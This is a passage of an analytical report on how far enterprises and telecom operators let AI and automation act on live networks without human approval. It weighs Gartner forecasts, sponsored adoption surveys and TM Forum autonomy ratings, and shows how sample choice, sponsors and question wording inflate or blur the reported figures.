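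Gartner kept the original ambition. Its definition of event intelligence still ends with automating the response, and it noted that vendors were adding AI agents, with expectations "being set once again toward fully automated remediation".

Renaming a market makes old forecasts harder to check, because analysts stop counting the old category. Gartner has used other names for similar ideas. In September 2024 it described "intelligent automation", which uses AI to make decisions and carry out actions in infrastructure, and expected it to become mainstream in five to ten years, so between 2029 and 2034. Fourteen months later, Gartner forecast that 70% of enterprises will deploy agentic AI in infrastructure operations by 2029, the early end of that range. The next name is "agentic NetOps". Gartner's *Market Guide for Agentic NetOps Software* (2026), the subject of a session scheduled for 8 December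 2026, covers AI agents for network operations and distinguishes them from AIOps.

### The forecasts and their scores

The table gives the best available measurement for each forecast. "No score" means the measurement covers something different from the forecast, or no suitable measurement is available.

| Forecast | Due | Best later measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of network teams use the command line as main interface, from 85% | 2020 | 50% of enterprises (Ramamoorthy) | Missed, though the share probably fell |
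| 10% of enterprises use intent-driven tools, from none | Apparently 2020 | Under 1% in 2023 (Gartner) | Missed |
| Over 1,000 large enterprises run intent-based systems, from under 15 | 2020 | Under 1,000 full deployments in 2023 (Gartner) | Missed |
| 35% of organisations expect a full intent-based network within two years, from 4% | About 2022 | Under 1% in 2023 (Gartner) | Missed |
| Juniper's Self-Driving Network | None | Command line "still dominates" (Juniper Networks) | No score |
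| Over 40% of projects to replace branch-office network equipment use SD-WAN or similar, from under 2% | 2018 | 58% of organisations had adopted SD-WAN (Cisco) | No exact score, but right about the direction |
| 55% of organisations use commercial network automation tools, from under 15% | 2021 | 71% of enterprises used some automation, including scripts (Juniper Networks) | No score |
| 70% of organisations adopt structured infrastructure automation, from 20% | 2025 | None | No score |
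| 25% of enterprises automate over half of network activities, from under 8% | 2025 | 67% of activities manual in 2025 (NetBrain) | No score, but probably missed |
| 30% of enterprises automate over half of network activities, from under 10% | 2026 | Over 65% of activities manual in April 2026 (BackBox) | No score yet, but probably a miss |
| 25% of enterprises have an AIOps platform serving two functions | 2019 | 18% for the most popular use of AI (*Machine Learning for Operations*) | Probably missed |
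| 40% of large enterprises use machine learning in IT operations | 2022 | None | No score |

Gartner predicted the direction of change correctly in every case where the outcome was measured. Nearly all the clear misses were forecasts that people would change how they work or let software run the whole process.

### Why so little authority changed hands

Almost no organization had a complete intent-based system in 2023, though not for lack of demand. Gartner estimated that year that such a system could cut the time needed to deliver network infrastructure by 50% to 90% and halve the number and length of outages.

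The equipment is part of the explanation. EMA (2024), a report from the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, describes network equipment as highly proprietary. Engineers can often reach its features best through the command line, even though many vendors have offered interfaces for other software for years. In 2023 Gartner found that full intent-based systems worked only in new or very homogeneous networks, and that defining intent for an existing network was hard. A supermarket chain with equipment from four manufacturers and twenty years of accumulated rules would first have to work out what each rule was for, though some of the engineers who wrote them will have left.

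Software that acts on a network also needs an accurate picture of it. Gartner judged that accurate, up-to-date records of network equipment were uncommon in many enterprises, and that most had no separate network for testing changes. The machine learning in AIOps needed large amounts of data and a long period of interaction with people before it was useful. An automation engineer told EMA that some teams write a hundred unrelated scripts of their own, which cause trouble when somebody tries to coordinate them.

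When researchers ask companies directly about obstacles, money and skills come up most often. Frey (2025), in *The Return of NetDevOps*, reports in full on the survey that NetBrain sponsored. NetDevOps means running a network with software development methods, such as automated testing. In the survey, 43% of respondents named the cost of new tools as an obstacle to it, 35% named a lack of software-development skills and 33% named a lack of networking skills. Grundemann found that 55% of organisations had no dedicated automation staff and that 73% of respondents were unsure of their own automation skills.

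Employers and vendors also had reasons to keep manual operations. According to Network Computing, Lerner put most of the blame on vendors but also criticised a culture of avoiding risk and performance targets that reward stability. An engineer judged on uptime gains little from a faster change and could lose a lot from a failed one. In TechTarget's *Gartner: Networking innovation in the cloud tops vendors*, Lerner argued that if vendors were improving how people operate networks, "we wouldn't be using manual-based CLIs as the primary interface". Vendors could reply that customers wanted command lines. Juniper says its operating system originally had only an interface for other software, and that it added a command line because customers asked for one.

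Trust is another factor, and the one that bears most directly on authority. McGillicuddy's *Only 37% of Enterprises are Fully Successful with Network Automation* reports on EMA's survey of 250 IT professionals working on formal automation projects, who ranked security risk as the biggest business challenge and cultural resistance third, after budget. A network engineer at a large pharmaceutical company told EMA about once pushing out an automated change that removed a single line of code and overloaded the processors of 50 devices. The engineer would probably have noticed the problem after the first few devices if making the change by hand.

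Network staff reacted to AI tools in the same way. In 2023 Gartner wrote that they tended to avoid risk and did not fully trust the fixes AI recommended, or wanted to check the results first, "which minimizes the value". Some also worried about their jobs. If a person must check every recommendation, the tool saves only the time spent on diagnosis. Gartner advised companies to begin with less critical tasks, track how often the recommendations were right, and automate more as the record improved. This advice is sensible, but it deliberately slows the handover.

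It is hard to tell how much each obstacle mattered. Only 23% of Frey's respondents named cultural resistance, far fewer than named cost or skills, so distrust alone probably doesn't explain the shortfall. But respondents may find it easier to blame a budget than themselves or their colleagues. Gartner knew about these obstacles when it made its forecasts, as Munch and colleagues listed manual processes and cultural resistance among the key findings of the report that predicted 1,000 intent-based networks.

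AI agents could remove some of the obstacles but not others. In Frey's survey, 86% of respondents agreed that agents could reduce their organisation's shortage of automation skills, and an agent that can write settings for any manufacturer's equipment would help with mixed networks. But 65% agreed that agents were too new for anyone to fully understand their value in networking. Agents also need accurate records and a safe place to test changes at least as much as scripts do.

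### The parts that did arrive

SD-WAN, or software-defined wide-area networking, is the clearest success. A shop or branch office often has several connections to the rest of the company, such as a private line and an ordinary internet link. SD-WAN software chooses between them for each kind of traffic, following a policy the company sets. If the policy gives priority to card payments, the software can move them to the other link when the first one slows down, without anyone's approval. This is delegated authority, and it closely resembles intent-based networking limited to a single decision.

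In September 2016 Gartner counted more than 2,000 paying customers for SD-WAN, up from a handful in June 2014. By 2023 it estimated about 120,000. SD-WAN was easier to adopt than a full intent-based network for several reasons. Lerner estimated that it often saved 40% or more compared with traditional arrangements, and companies could switch when a telecom contract expired. It replaced the equipment at the edge of the network, so nobody had to reinterpret every old rule inside the network. A bad choice of path also does limited harm, because the software can switch back. Gartner estimated that 60% to 70% of SD-WAN buyers used managed services, so many companies had handed the work to an outside provider as well as to software.

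Automation went further in routine maintenance than in repair. In Frey's survey, 45% of organisations had fully automated software updates and patches, and 39% had fully automated backing up and restoring device settings. Only 32% had fully automated diagnosis and troubleshooting, and 27% had fully automated setting up services for users. Most of the rest had partially automated these tasks, which could mean anything from one script to nearly the whole job.

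Intent-based networking has come back in a different form. According to Itential's summary of the April 2026 guide, Gartner now sees written specifications replacing configuration files as the way companies control their networks. An engineer describes the desired network in a document, and an AI agent plans the change and writes the settings, a translation step that very few earlier products could perform. Gartner has seen this only among its most mature clients, often technology companies, where a person still approves the settings before they reach the network.

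## What adoption surveys show, and how sponsors and wording shape them

Most current figures on whether companies let AI act on live systems come from surveys, and they appear to conflict. According to Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), 80% of network operators are comfortable with AI having high or full autonomy on live networks. In October 2026 Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring IT systems, announced that 77% of organisations were hesitant to let AI make operational decisions without human approval. Both results can be right because Cisco's 80% includes people who want to approve the AI's actions.

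### How Riverbed's 77% changed in the retelling

Riverbed surveyed 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight* that 90% of organisations want to use agentic AI to support autonomous IT operations. Only 24% extensively trust AI recommendations with limited human review, and 21% expect full autonomy within a year.

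Other write-ups changed the verb in the 77% result. In the headline of The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026), 77% of organisations "Require Human Approval". Kobie (2026) wrote in *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* that they "didn't want to allow" AI to decide alone. Pogorelec (2026) used "hesitates" in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*. Riverbed's chief marketing officer, Jim Gargan, also said "hesitant", so respondents probably saw that word.

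If 77% of organisations required approval, at most 23% could have delegated any authority over operational decisions. The share that is hesitant does not set such a limit, because a hesitant company can still let an agent restart servers at night. A manager with mild doubts can also give the same survey answer as one who forbids delegation.

Two more of Riverbed's results changed in the same way. In the headline about companies requiring approval, 90% "plan" to pursue autonomous IT, where the three journalists wrote "want". Lagonsin reported that organisations had automated 19% of their IT operations on average, which Kobie reported as one in five organisations running automated operations. The average could be 19% if every organisation had automated about a fifth of its operations and none was close to running them without people.

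Sponsors sometimes reword their own survey results. Extreme Networks, a network equipment maker, surveyed 200 senior executives for its *State of AI for Networking 2026*. One heading in the report is that 93% "trust AI-powered networking", but the result under it is that 93% believe such networking helps to reduce security risk. Someone could believe that without letting the AI change anything.

### What Cisco counted as autonomy

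Cisco ran its survey with the research firm Omdia and presented the combined result, that 80% of respondents would accept an autonomous role for AI, under the heading "The Autonomy Consensus Already Happened". Desmond (2026), in *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role*, reported that 56% of respondents would accept a high or fully autonomous role only if a person approved the AI's actions, and 24% would accept AI acting with no human oversight. The condition set by the 56% gives the AI no delegated authority.

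In the same survey, 82% were comfortable with AI making some categories of production change on its own. If the percentages share a base, at least 38% of respondents both wanted a person to approve the AI's actions and were willing to let it make some changes alone (56 + 82 − 100). They may have had different actions in mind for each answer, such as reconfiguring a central router for the first and resetting an office wireless access point for the second. Respondents can't express that difference when answering a single question about overall autonomy.

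Cisco also reported that 51% have agentic AI in production, but its preview of the report describes this as 51% of organisations that use AI in one place and 51% of all organisations in another. Desmond reported that three-quarters of respondents use AI in network operations, so the first version would mean about 38% of the whole sample (0.51 × 0.75). He described the agents as taking corrective action rather than only giving advice, which could still include actions that a person has approved.

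In the boldest result, 84% of respondents expect to reach an "AI-led" operating model within twelve months. A month later, Gartner reported that nearly 0% of organisations were using agents with minimal human involvement in IT operations. Either "AI-led" implies much less autonomy than Gartner's phrase, or the respondents are very optimistic, as Cisco's earlier respondents were about intent-based networks.

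### VentureBeat's nineteen-point fall

Companies often test an agent's work with automated evaluations, in which software scores the result against set criteria. The technology news site VentureBeat asked its readers and panel members whether companies let an agent's changes go into production based on those scores alone, without human review.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents either allowed them to make production changes in August 2026 or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. Over the same month, the share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

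Plumb's headline describes 56% of respondents as trusting agents to make production changes on their own, but that figure includes plans as well as current practice. In August, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or kinds of change. The other 24% were still working towards allowing them.

A change in the mix of respondents, which Plumb considered as a possible cause, does not explain the fall. Respondents with the final say on buying AI made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August sample, but the share of them allowing or planning unreviewed changes fell from 88% to 61%. In July, these buyers were also more permissive than the other respondents, at 88% against roughly 65% (assuming both groups were equally likely to have agents), so a larger share of buyers should have raised the August figure slightly.

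It still seems unlikely that so many companies changed their minds in one month. Respondents' use of OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% that month, and companies rarely adopt software that fast. Each survey wave was a separate, self-selected group, so a simpler explanation for both jumps is that VentureBeat reached different companies each time. The August sample was also small. About 118 of its 140 respondents had autonomous agents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Plumb calls the rise in human review statistically significant, but a significance test accounts only for chance, not for who chose to answer.

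Some of the caution may be real. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass internal tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed, within the previous twelve months. But the share of respondents who expected human review to grow more than any other reliability investment was 31% in July and 30% in August, and it might have risen if companies were turning towards human review.

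### What the questions leave undefined

EMA asked network staff about closed loops directly. McGillicuddy (2026), in *AI-Driven NetOps*, reports a November 2025 survey of 458 IT professionals in North America and Europe who work with their company's network management tools. Broadcom, which sells software of that kind, distributes the summary. EMA asked to what extent the respondent's organisation was "ready to allow" its AI tools to act on the network without human involvement. The answers on offer were about something else:

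- "We want to do this extensively", which 47.6% chose.
- "We want to do this selectively (low-risk operations only)", which 50% chose.
- "We don't want to do this at all", which 2% chose.
- "Don't know", which 0.4% chose.

Companies that wanted a closed loop but were years from being ready had to pick one of the first two answers, as did companies that already ran one. McGillicuddy therefore writes that 98% are "interested", which fairly describes the answers but does not answer the original question about readiness.

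Other results suggest that the interest is shallower than the 98% figure implies. Only 31% of respondents completely trusted the information from their AI tools, so at least one in six wanted AI to act extensively without people but did not completely trust its information. About 47% said the tools gave false or mistaken insights somewhat or very often. Change and configuration management ranked eighth of nine, at 37%, among the engineering tasks respondents most wanted to improve with AI. A network tools architect at a large retailer told EMA that configuration changes were "a big no-no".

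Survey terms can also be so broad that scripts count as AI that acts without approval. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In it, 56% said their teams' robotic process automation could act within defined rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval, and 54% said the same of standalone tools that write text or code. Robotic process automation usually means scripts that imitate a person's clicks and typing. A text generator that drafts emails nobody checks would also count, though it has no access to any system.

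Definitions can also change within a single report. Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) gives 69% as the share of agents' decisions that a person verifies, but later describes people validating agents' decisions at more than two-thirds of the responding companies, which is a different quantity. Only 47% of respondents listed human review of agents' outputs among their validation measures. It is hard to see how people verify 69% of the decisions if fewer than half of the companies have people review the output, unless Dynatrace also counts people who glance at the results of automated checks.

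### Who gives the answers

Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 919 senior leaders directly involved in developing or implementing agentic AI, all of whom had at least one agentic project. The finding that 72% use agents in IT operations and software delivery therefore applies to companies that had already adopted agents, and the share of all companies must be lower. Cisco similarly surveyed 650 executives who all had a stake in their organisation's agentic AI strategy.

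Samples like these can produce unanimous answers. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), all 500 senior executives surveyed by the agent vendor CrewAI planned to expand their use of agents. While 65% already used agents, 81% described adoption as fully scaled or actively expanding, so at least 16% apparently reported scaled or expanding adoption without yet using agents. In Riverbed's 2026 survey, every respondent considered agentic AI important. When all respondents give the same answer, we can't use it to distinguish companies that have delegated authority to agents from those that haven't.

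Gartner (2025) had a less selective sample and got more cautious answers. In May and June 2025 it surveyed 360 IT application leaders, who run business software, at organisations with at least 250 employees. Three-quarters were piloting or deploying some form of AI agent, or had already deployed one. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which work without human oversight. Only the 15% figure includes organisations that were merely considering agents, so the gap in actual deployment was probably wider.

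Sponsors often state a margin of error, which can make a sample look more representative than it is. PagerDuty gives 2.53 percentage points for a survey of 1,500 executives, and Dynatrace gives 3.2 for its survey of 919 leaders. Both match the standard formula for a random sample, 98 divided by the square root of the sample size. That formula accounts only for chance differences between samples. Agencies usually find executives through panels of people who have agreed to answer surveys, often for a reward, and the formula doesn't account for how those people differ from executives who never sign up.

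The mix of jobs among respondents also affects a survey's overall figure, even when the companies are the same. Riverbed's *The Future of IT Operations in the AI Era* (2025) reports an earlier survey, run by the agency Coleman Parkes, in which 42% of business leaders but only 25% of technical specialists thought their organisation was fully prepared for AI projects. Riverbed's overall figure was 36%, the weighted average for 800 leaders and 400 specialists ((800 × 42 + 400 × 25) ÷ 1,200 ≈ 36). It would have been about 34% with equal numbers of each and 25% with specialists alone.

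Senior people also tend to report more autonomy. Darktrace, which sells AI for cyber security, found that 14% of security professionals let AI take some corrective actions independently, but 18% of executives believed their security staff did. Chief executives expect the most autonomy. In a survey Gartner (2026) published in April, 27% expected their organisations to operate primarily without human intervention by the end of 2028.

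Executives might know about projects in other departments that an engineer never sees. But the people who work with the company's data every day are probably better judges of questions such as whether it is good enough. Scepticism also varies among technical staff. EMA found network engineering teams more open to closed loops than security teams, and more trusting of AI than security and architecture staff.

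### Trust in a crisis

In an often-quoted result from PagerDuty's survey, 81% of executives said they trust AI agents to act for their organisation during a crisis, such as an outage or a security event. According to PagerDuty's *Three-Quarters of Companies Now Consider AI Essential to Operations*, Wakefield Research surveyed 1,500 executives, whom it invited by email, in July and early August 2025. All were directors or above at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Wakefield set quotas of 250 for each of six countries, half from IT and half from the rest of the business.

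The result suits PagerDuty's business. Half the sample worked outside IT and may never have handled an outage. More importantly, "take action" covers everything from paging an engineer to shutting down a data centre. The same executives seem to have had reservations, since 85% thought their organisation needed better procedures for detecting errors by AI tools. Yet 96% were at least somewhat confident that their company could detect and contain AI failures before they disrupted operations. Perhaps many people readily agree with any statement in a survey.

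Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*, reported a survey from the same month that appears to show the opposite. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services asked 603 business and technology leaders about agents. Only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes autonomously, 43% trusted them only with limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or processes outside the core.

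The two survey results are more compatible than they look. In the survey paid for by Workato, which sells an automation platform, and Amazon Web Services, only 6% fully trust agents with core processes, but 88% trust them with at least something, which is not far from PagerDuty's 81%. An executive who lets an agent sort alerts could say yes to PagerDuty and still fall well short of full trust in core processes. The sponsors' interests can't explain the difference, because Workato and Amazon Web Services both gain if companies trust agents more.

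### What sponsors find

Sponsors' influence is easier to see in the choice of subject than in the size of the numbers. Many of these surveys uncover a need for roughly what the sponsor sells:

- Riverbed, which sells monitoring across networks, applications and devices, found that 96% consider such visibility important and only 17% have it fully unified.
- Dynatrace, which also sells monitoring, concluded that companies need "observability", a trade term for monitoring in depth, to control their agents.
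- Extreme Networks found that 94% are more likely to invest in AI built into the networking platform.
- Workato's survey found that 74% are working on or planning "enterprise orchestration", which connects applications and data so that agents can use them.

Discouraging results can therefore help a vendor, as encouraging ones can. Gargan presents the hesitation in Riverbed's 77% as a gap that the company helps customers close with better data and governance, even though the figure seems to weaken its sales pitch.

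Cisco also uses its survey to argue that companies have no choice. It calculates that a company with about 4,100 alerts a day, half of them from the network, would need around 100 specialists to investigate every network alert by hand, with each specialist handling 21 a day. The arithmetic is right, but Cisco assumes that each alert needs its own investigation, and AIOps products can group related alerts without any authority to change the network.

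Selective publication is harder to assess because outsiders don't know which results a company kept back, but the order of publication gives some indication. Cisco released a four-page preview built around three findings before the full report. The preview's headline figures include the 80% and the 84%, while the conditions respondents attached, including approval gates, policy limits and override mechanisms, appear only in the text near the end. Cisco says all 1,396 respondents wanted these conditions, though Desmond gives the sample as 1,000.

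### What surveys can still measure

A survey can measure delegated authority if it asks about present practice and separates acting alone from acting after approval. In Darktrace's survey, which did both, 14% of respondents reported AI that acts independently, 70% AI that acts with human approval, 13% AI that only recommends, and 2% AI with no role in decisions. These options closely match the arrangements on Anne's server, though Darktrace asked about security operations, where AI may have to act within seconds.

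The table groups the results by what respondents were actually reporting.

| Survey | What the percentage counts | Kind of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | Security AI takes some corrective actions alone | Present practice | 14% |
| VentureBeat (Plumb) | Unreviewed production changes for some low-risk agents or changes | Present practice, companies with agents | 32% |
| Vanson Bourne (Pogorelec) | AI acts without routine review, scripts included | Present practice, as managers see it | 54–59% |
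| Gartner | Fully autonomous agents, under consideration or further along | Practice and interest | 15% |
| Riverbed (Lagonsin) | Full autonomy within a year | Expectation | 21% |
| Cisco (Desmond) | Comfortable with no human oversight | Attitude | 24% |
| EMA (McGillicuddy) | Want extensive closed-loop operation | Attitude | 48% |
| PagerDuty | Trust agents to act in a crisis | Attitude | 81% |

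Among the answers about present practice, the Darktrace and VentureBeat figures are the most useful for judging authority, because both describe actions on working systems without approval. Both are probably too high, because the two surveys reach people with an interest in AI and VentureBeat's figure leaves out companies without agents. Among all 140 of VentureBeat's August respondents, 27% allowed some unreviewed changes.

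Repeating a question can also reveal a trend even when the level is wrong, because a constant bias cancels out. If executives always overstate their progress by ten points, the year-to-year change is still correct. This works only if the wording and the kind of respondent stay the same, which is why the fall in VentureBeat's survey results is weak evidence even though the question was repeated.

EMA has surveyed network management every two years since 2008. NETSCOUT's *Key Takeaways from the EMA Network Management Megatrends 2026* reports that 31% of 352 IT professionals rated their network operations completely successful in 2026, down from 42% in 2024. This matters for the handover to AI because teams that feel they are failing have a reason to want help but may also have less time to introduce it safely. In EMA's AI survey, the largest companies were the least successful, so a larger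 share of big companies in the 2026 sample could account for some of the fall.

Riverbed's two surveys had the same number of respondents, and both covered seven countries. *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that hesitation rose by four points in a year, while the share of respondents whose returns from AI projects met or exceeded their goals rose from 87% to 91%. It also cites the 63% who increased their spending on AI as a sign that caution isn't slowing investment, but in the 2025 survey 78% reported an increase. If Riverbed asked the same question both times, most companies are still raising their AI budgets, but fewer are than before.

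Riverbed's four-point rise in hesitation is small, but it is in the same direction as VentureBeat's much larger shift towards human review. Neither result suggests that companies are using agents less. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reports that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology professionals in 177 countries. Their use of agents at work had risen sharply over the past year, but most of their organisations still limited what the agents could do on their own.

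## How telecom operators rate the autonomy of their networks

Telecom operators rate the autonomy of their networks on a shared scale maintained by TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers. This should make their claims easier to check than survey answers such as "AI-led" or "hesitant". In 2023, five operators promised to reach the second-highest level by 2025, and since June 2025 TM Forum has offered outside validation of the ratings. But a rating can describe a single task or a whole national network, and the figures that operators, consultants and journalists quote often mix the two.

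### What happens at each level

The scale runs from 0 to 5. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides network operation into five activities: observing the network's condition, analysing what is wrong, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision, and setting the goal, which TM Forum calls the intent. It assigns each activity to people, the system, or both.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
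|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Helps with monitoring | Everything else |
| 1, assisted | Shares noticing and carrying out | Analyse, decide and set goals |
| 2, partial | Carries out; shares noticing and analysis | Decide and set goals |
| 3, conditional | Notices and carries out; shares analysis and decisions | Set goals; share analysis and decisions |
| 4, high | Notices, analyses, decides and carries out, in selected scenarios | Share the setting of goals |
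| 5, full | Everything, in all scenarios | Nothing |

Suppose a mobile mast is dropping calls because its antenna points too low. At Level 1, software helps collect the measurements and can apply an angle an engineer specifies. At Level 3, it works with engineers to diagnose the problem and choose a new angle. At Level 4, the system detects the dropped calls, finds the cause, and chooses and applies the angle, while people set only the acceptable number of dropped calls. At Level 5, it would set that target as well. TM Forum's example of Level 5 is a system that weighs customers' experience against the network's carbon footprint, though TM Forum expects that some operators may never want that much autonomy.

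The levels only roughly indicate how much authority operators have delegated to software. At Level 2 people make the decisions, but TM Forum's description of that level includes closed loops that follow fixed rules. These are consistent if people decide in advance by writing the rules, as Google's engineers did with the Decider program. Software at a Level 2 operator can therefore change equipment without anyone approving each change.

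Level 3 is vaguer. 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, part of the standards for mobile networks, defines a shared task as one that people and the system accomplish together, but leaves the division of work to each scenario. One Level 3 operator might approve every repair, while another might let the system fix small faults alone and approve only large repairs.

A Level 4 system clearly has delegated authority, with exceptions. Under the blueprint's plan for handling faults, the system automatically handles at least 90% of fault types. People still replace hardware on site, review certain remote repairs and high-risk commands, and take over when the system escalates a fault. They therefore review only the exceptions and approve the most dangerous actions in advance, much as the six cyber-security agencies recommend. How much authority a Level 4 system has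 depends on which commands its operator classes as high-risk.

### How a network gets its rating

An operator rates one scenario at a time, meaning one kind of work in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio access network (the masts and the equipment attached to them). Staff answer a questionnaire with weighted questions, the Autonomous Network Level Evaluation Tool (ANLET). One question, worth 5%, is whether the system can filter out redundant alarms. The best answer is that it does so automatically, followed by filtering with rules that people wrote, filtering by people using the system, and filtering by hand. The weighted answers give a decimal score, such as 2.8.

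That question is about what the system supports, so the score partly measures capability. An operator could give the best answer for a function that its engineers seldom leave running unattended.

Two dozen operators tried the tool in 2024. Their average level was 2.8 for managing faults in the radio network and 2.5 in the core network, which connects calls and data sessions. TM Forum called these levels relatively low, given that some of the same operators had committed to Level 4 by 2025. TM Forum had to revise the questionnaires halfway through the trial because the first versions did not produce comparable scores.

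Before TM Forum began validating scores in June 2025, operators scored their own networks and needed no outside confirmation. According to the announcement in Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress* (2025), only people who have completed TM Forum's training may conduct and submit an assessment. The Danish network company TDC NET, working with the equipment maker Ericsson, received the first Level 4 validation, for saving energy in its radio network.

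Validation improves on self-assessment, but the assessors have ties to the industry. IBM was among the first 13 member companies with certified staff. TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025) reported that IBM was also among the suppliers that supported operators in the next round of awards. According to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026), TM Forum judged its own questionnaire too subjective and high-level, and is working on improvements.

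### The target for 2025

When TM Forum (2023) launched its Autonomous Networks Manifesto in September 2023, its announcement named only five operators as committing to Level 4 by 2025, although many accounts describe that target as a promise by the whole industry. The five were AIS of Thailand, China Mobile, MTN Group of South Africa, Orange of France and Telefónica of Spain, and Orange's aim was Level 4 "for some processes". The manifesto had 31 signatories, of which 14 were operators and 17 were suppliers and consultancies, including Huawei, Ericsson, Microsoft and Accenture.

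The version of the manifesto that TM Forum now publishes includes no autonomy level or date. Signatories agree to endorse TM Forum's designs, use its rating method and take part in anonymous surveys, and they acknowledge that the document is not legally binding.

Later accounts merged the manifesto with the five operators' promise. *How autonomous operations can redefine CSP transformation*, by the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services, says 31 "telco heavyweights" committed to Level 4 by the end of 2025. More than half of the 31 did not run a network. Boasman-Patel, who leads TM Forum's work on autonomous networks, wrote in *Introducing TM Forum's Autonomous Network Mission* that more than 70 signatories had committed to a narrower goal with more time to reach it, Level 4 "in key domains by 2025–2027".

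If the promise was only to reach Level 4 for some kind of work, at least two of the five operators kept it. Bain & Company's *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks* lists validated scores of 4.0 for China Mobile and AIS in saving radio energy, and for two of China Mobile's provincial companies in managing faults on their internet-protocol (IP) networks. Telefónica announced Level 4 for projects in Brazil and Germany based on the questionnaire. MTN's South African company received a certificate in November 2025, but TM Forum did not name Orange among the holders at that time.

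At least two of the five operators fell short of "level 4 autonomous networks", the wording in the 2023 headline. AIS scored 3.8 for radio faults and 3.6 for core network faults in November 2025. China Mobile was still planning a nationwide rollout over the following three years, with a target of about 2028, according to Bain & Company's *Accelerating Autonomous Networks*.

### Forty validations and 21% of respondents

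Telecoms Tech News (2026) reported that TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators by June 2026, and that 81% of operators were aiming for Level 4 or above by 2030. But in TM Forum's March 2026 survey, only 21% of respondents rated their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier.

Telecoms Tech News attributes the difference to scope, since a TM Forum validation covers one scenario while the survey covers everything an operator runs. An operator with two scenarios at Level 4 and eight at Level 2 would average 2.4. It would hold two Level 4 certificates but still be among the 79% of respondents below Level 3.

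The number of validations is unclear. TM Forum had awarded 48 certificates by November 2025 but reported only 40 seven months later. The smaller number may include only Level 4, since TM Forum also certifies Levels 2 and 3. In November it counted 21 "operator networks" among that month's recipients, but eleven were provincial companies of China Mobile or China Telecom, and only twelve separate operators received certificates.

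The rise from 19% to 21% is also too small to mean much. TM Forum surveyed 125 people at 80 companies, so two percentage points are two or three people, and some companies had more than one respondent. *A regional guide to autonomous networks progress* (Webb, 2025), a TM Forum survey from February to April 2025, had already found 17% at Level 3 and 4% at Level 4, or 21% in total. These surveys show no sign that operators as a whole moved up the scale in the year when the first validations appeared.

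Operators had expected to move much faster. According to a press release from a TM Forum summit in Copenhagen, carried by Total Telecom, 70% expected to reach Level 3 or beyond by 2025. In Webb's survey, 69% were aiming for at least Level 3 by 2026. Respondents to Cisco's survey were similarly over-optimistic about intent-based networks.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far operators have come vary even more widely. Bain and TM Forum surveyed operators' technology chiefs in 2025. Rahul Kumar of IBM Consulting gave another figure when TM Forum launched validation, and Fierce Network quoted a less favorable study by the consultancy Accenture.

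| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bain & Company, technology chiefs | Operators at Level 4 or 5 "in select domains" | 20% |
| Kumar, IBM | Operators that say they have Level 4 networks | 6% |
| Webb | Respondents whose company has reached Level 4 | 4% |
| Accenture, in Fierce Network | Operators at Level 0 or 1 | 79% |
| Bain & Company, questionnaire results | Average score of the scenarios that operators tested in 2025 | 3.7 |

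The first three figures are more consistent than they look, because an operator with a single Level 4 scenario counts towards Bain's 20% but probably shouldn't count towards the 6% or the 4%. Webb suspects that even the 4% were thinking of one domain or process.

Accenture's 79% is harder to reconcile with the other figures, because Webb found only 48% at Level 0 or 1 and both figures appear to describe whole companies. The most likely reason is a difference in respondents, since people who answer a TM Forum survey probably work for operators that already follow its programme. Region also affects the results, in different directions. Webb's survey had no respondents from China, where operators hold many of the certificates, and Bain's questionnaire data include nobody from North America.

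TM Forum's own summaries also conflict. Webb and Bushaus (2024), in *Autonomous networks*, place most operators between Levels 2 and 3, whereas Heavy Reading's *Plotting a Course Toward Autonomous Operations* (2025) cites TM Forum in placing most at Level 1 or 2. Webb's survey supports the lower placing, with 67% at Level 1 or 2 and 48% at Level 2 or 3. The higher placing matches the 2024 trial's scores for fault management, which operators chose to automate early.

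The choice of scenario probably inflates the 3.7 too, because operators decide what to test and are unlikely to start with their weakest area. Bain found that the average rose by about 1.1 points between 2024 and 2025, but the 2024 trial covered only fault management and core network stability, and TM Forum has since added easier work such as saving energy. In a like-for-like comparison, AIS's validated score for radio faults rose from 3.2 in October 2024 to 3.8 in November 2025, about half as much as the average. AIS is only one operator, and among the leaders, but the true improvement is probably well below 1.1 points.

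Scores vary widely between kinds of work, so an overall average is less informative than the separate scores. In Bain's data, energy saving averages 3.9, fault management 2.7, and changes to network equipment and settings only 1.9. Bain blames old management software, mixed equipment and data scattered across departments. Risk may also play a part. A system that turns off some radio capacity at night can turn it back on when demand returns, but a wrong setting on a central router can cut off a region, and perhaps the engineers' own access to the router.

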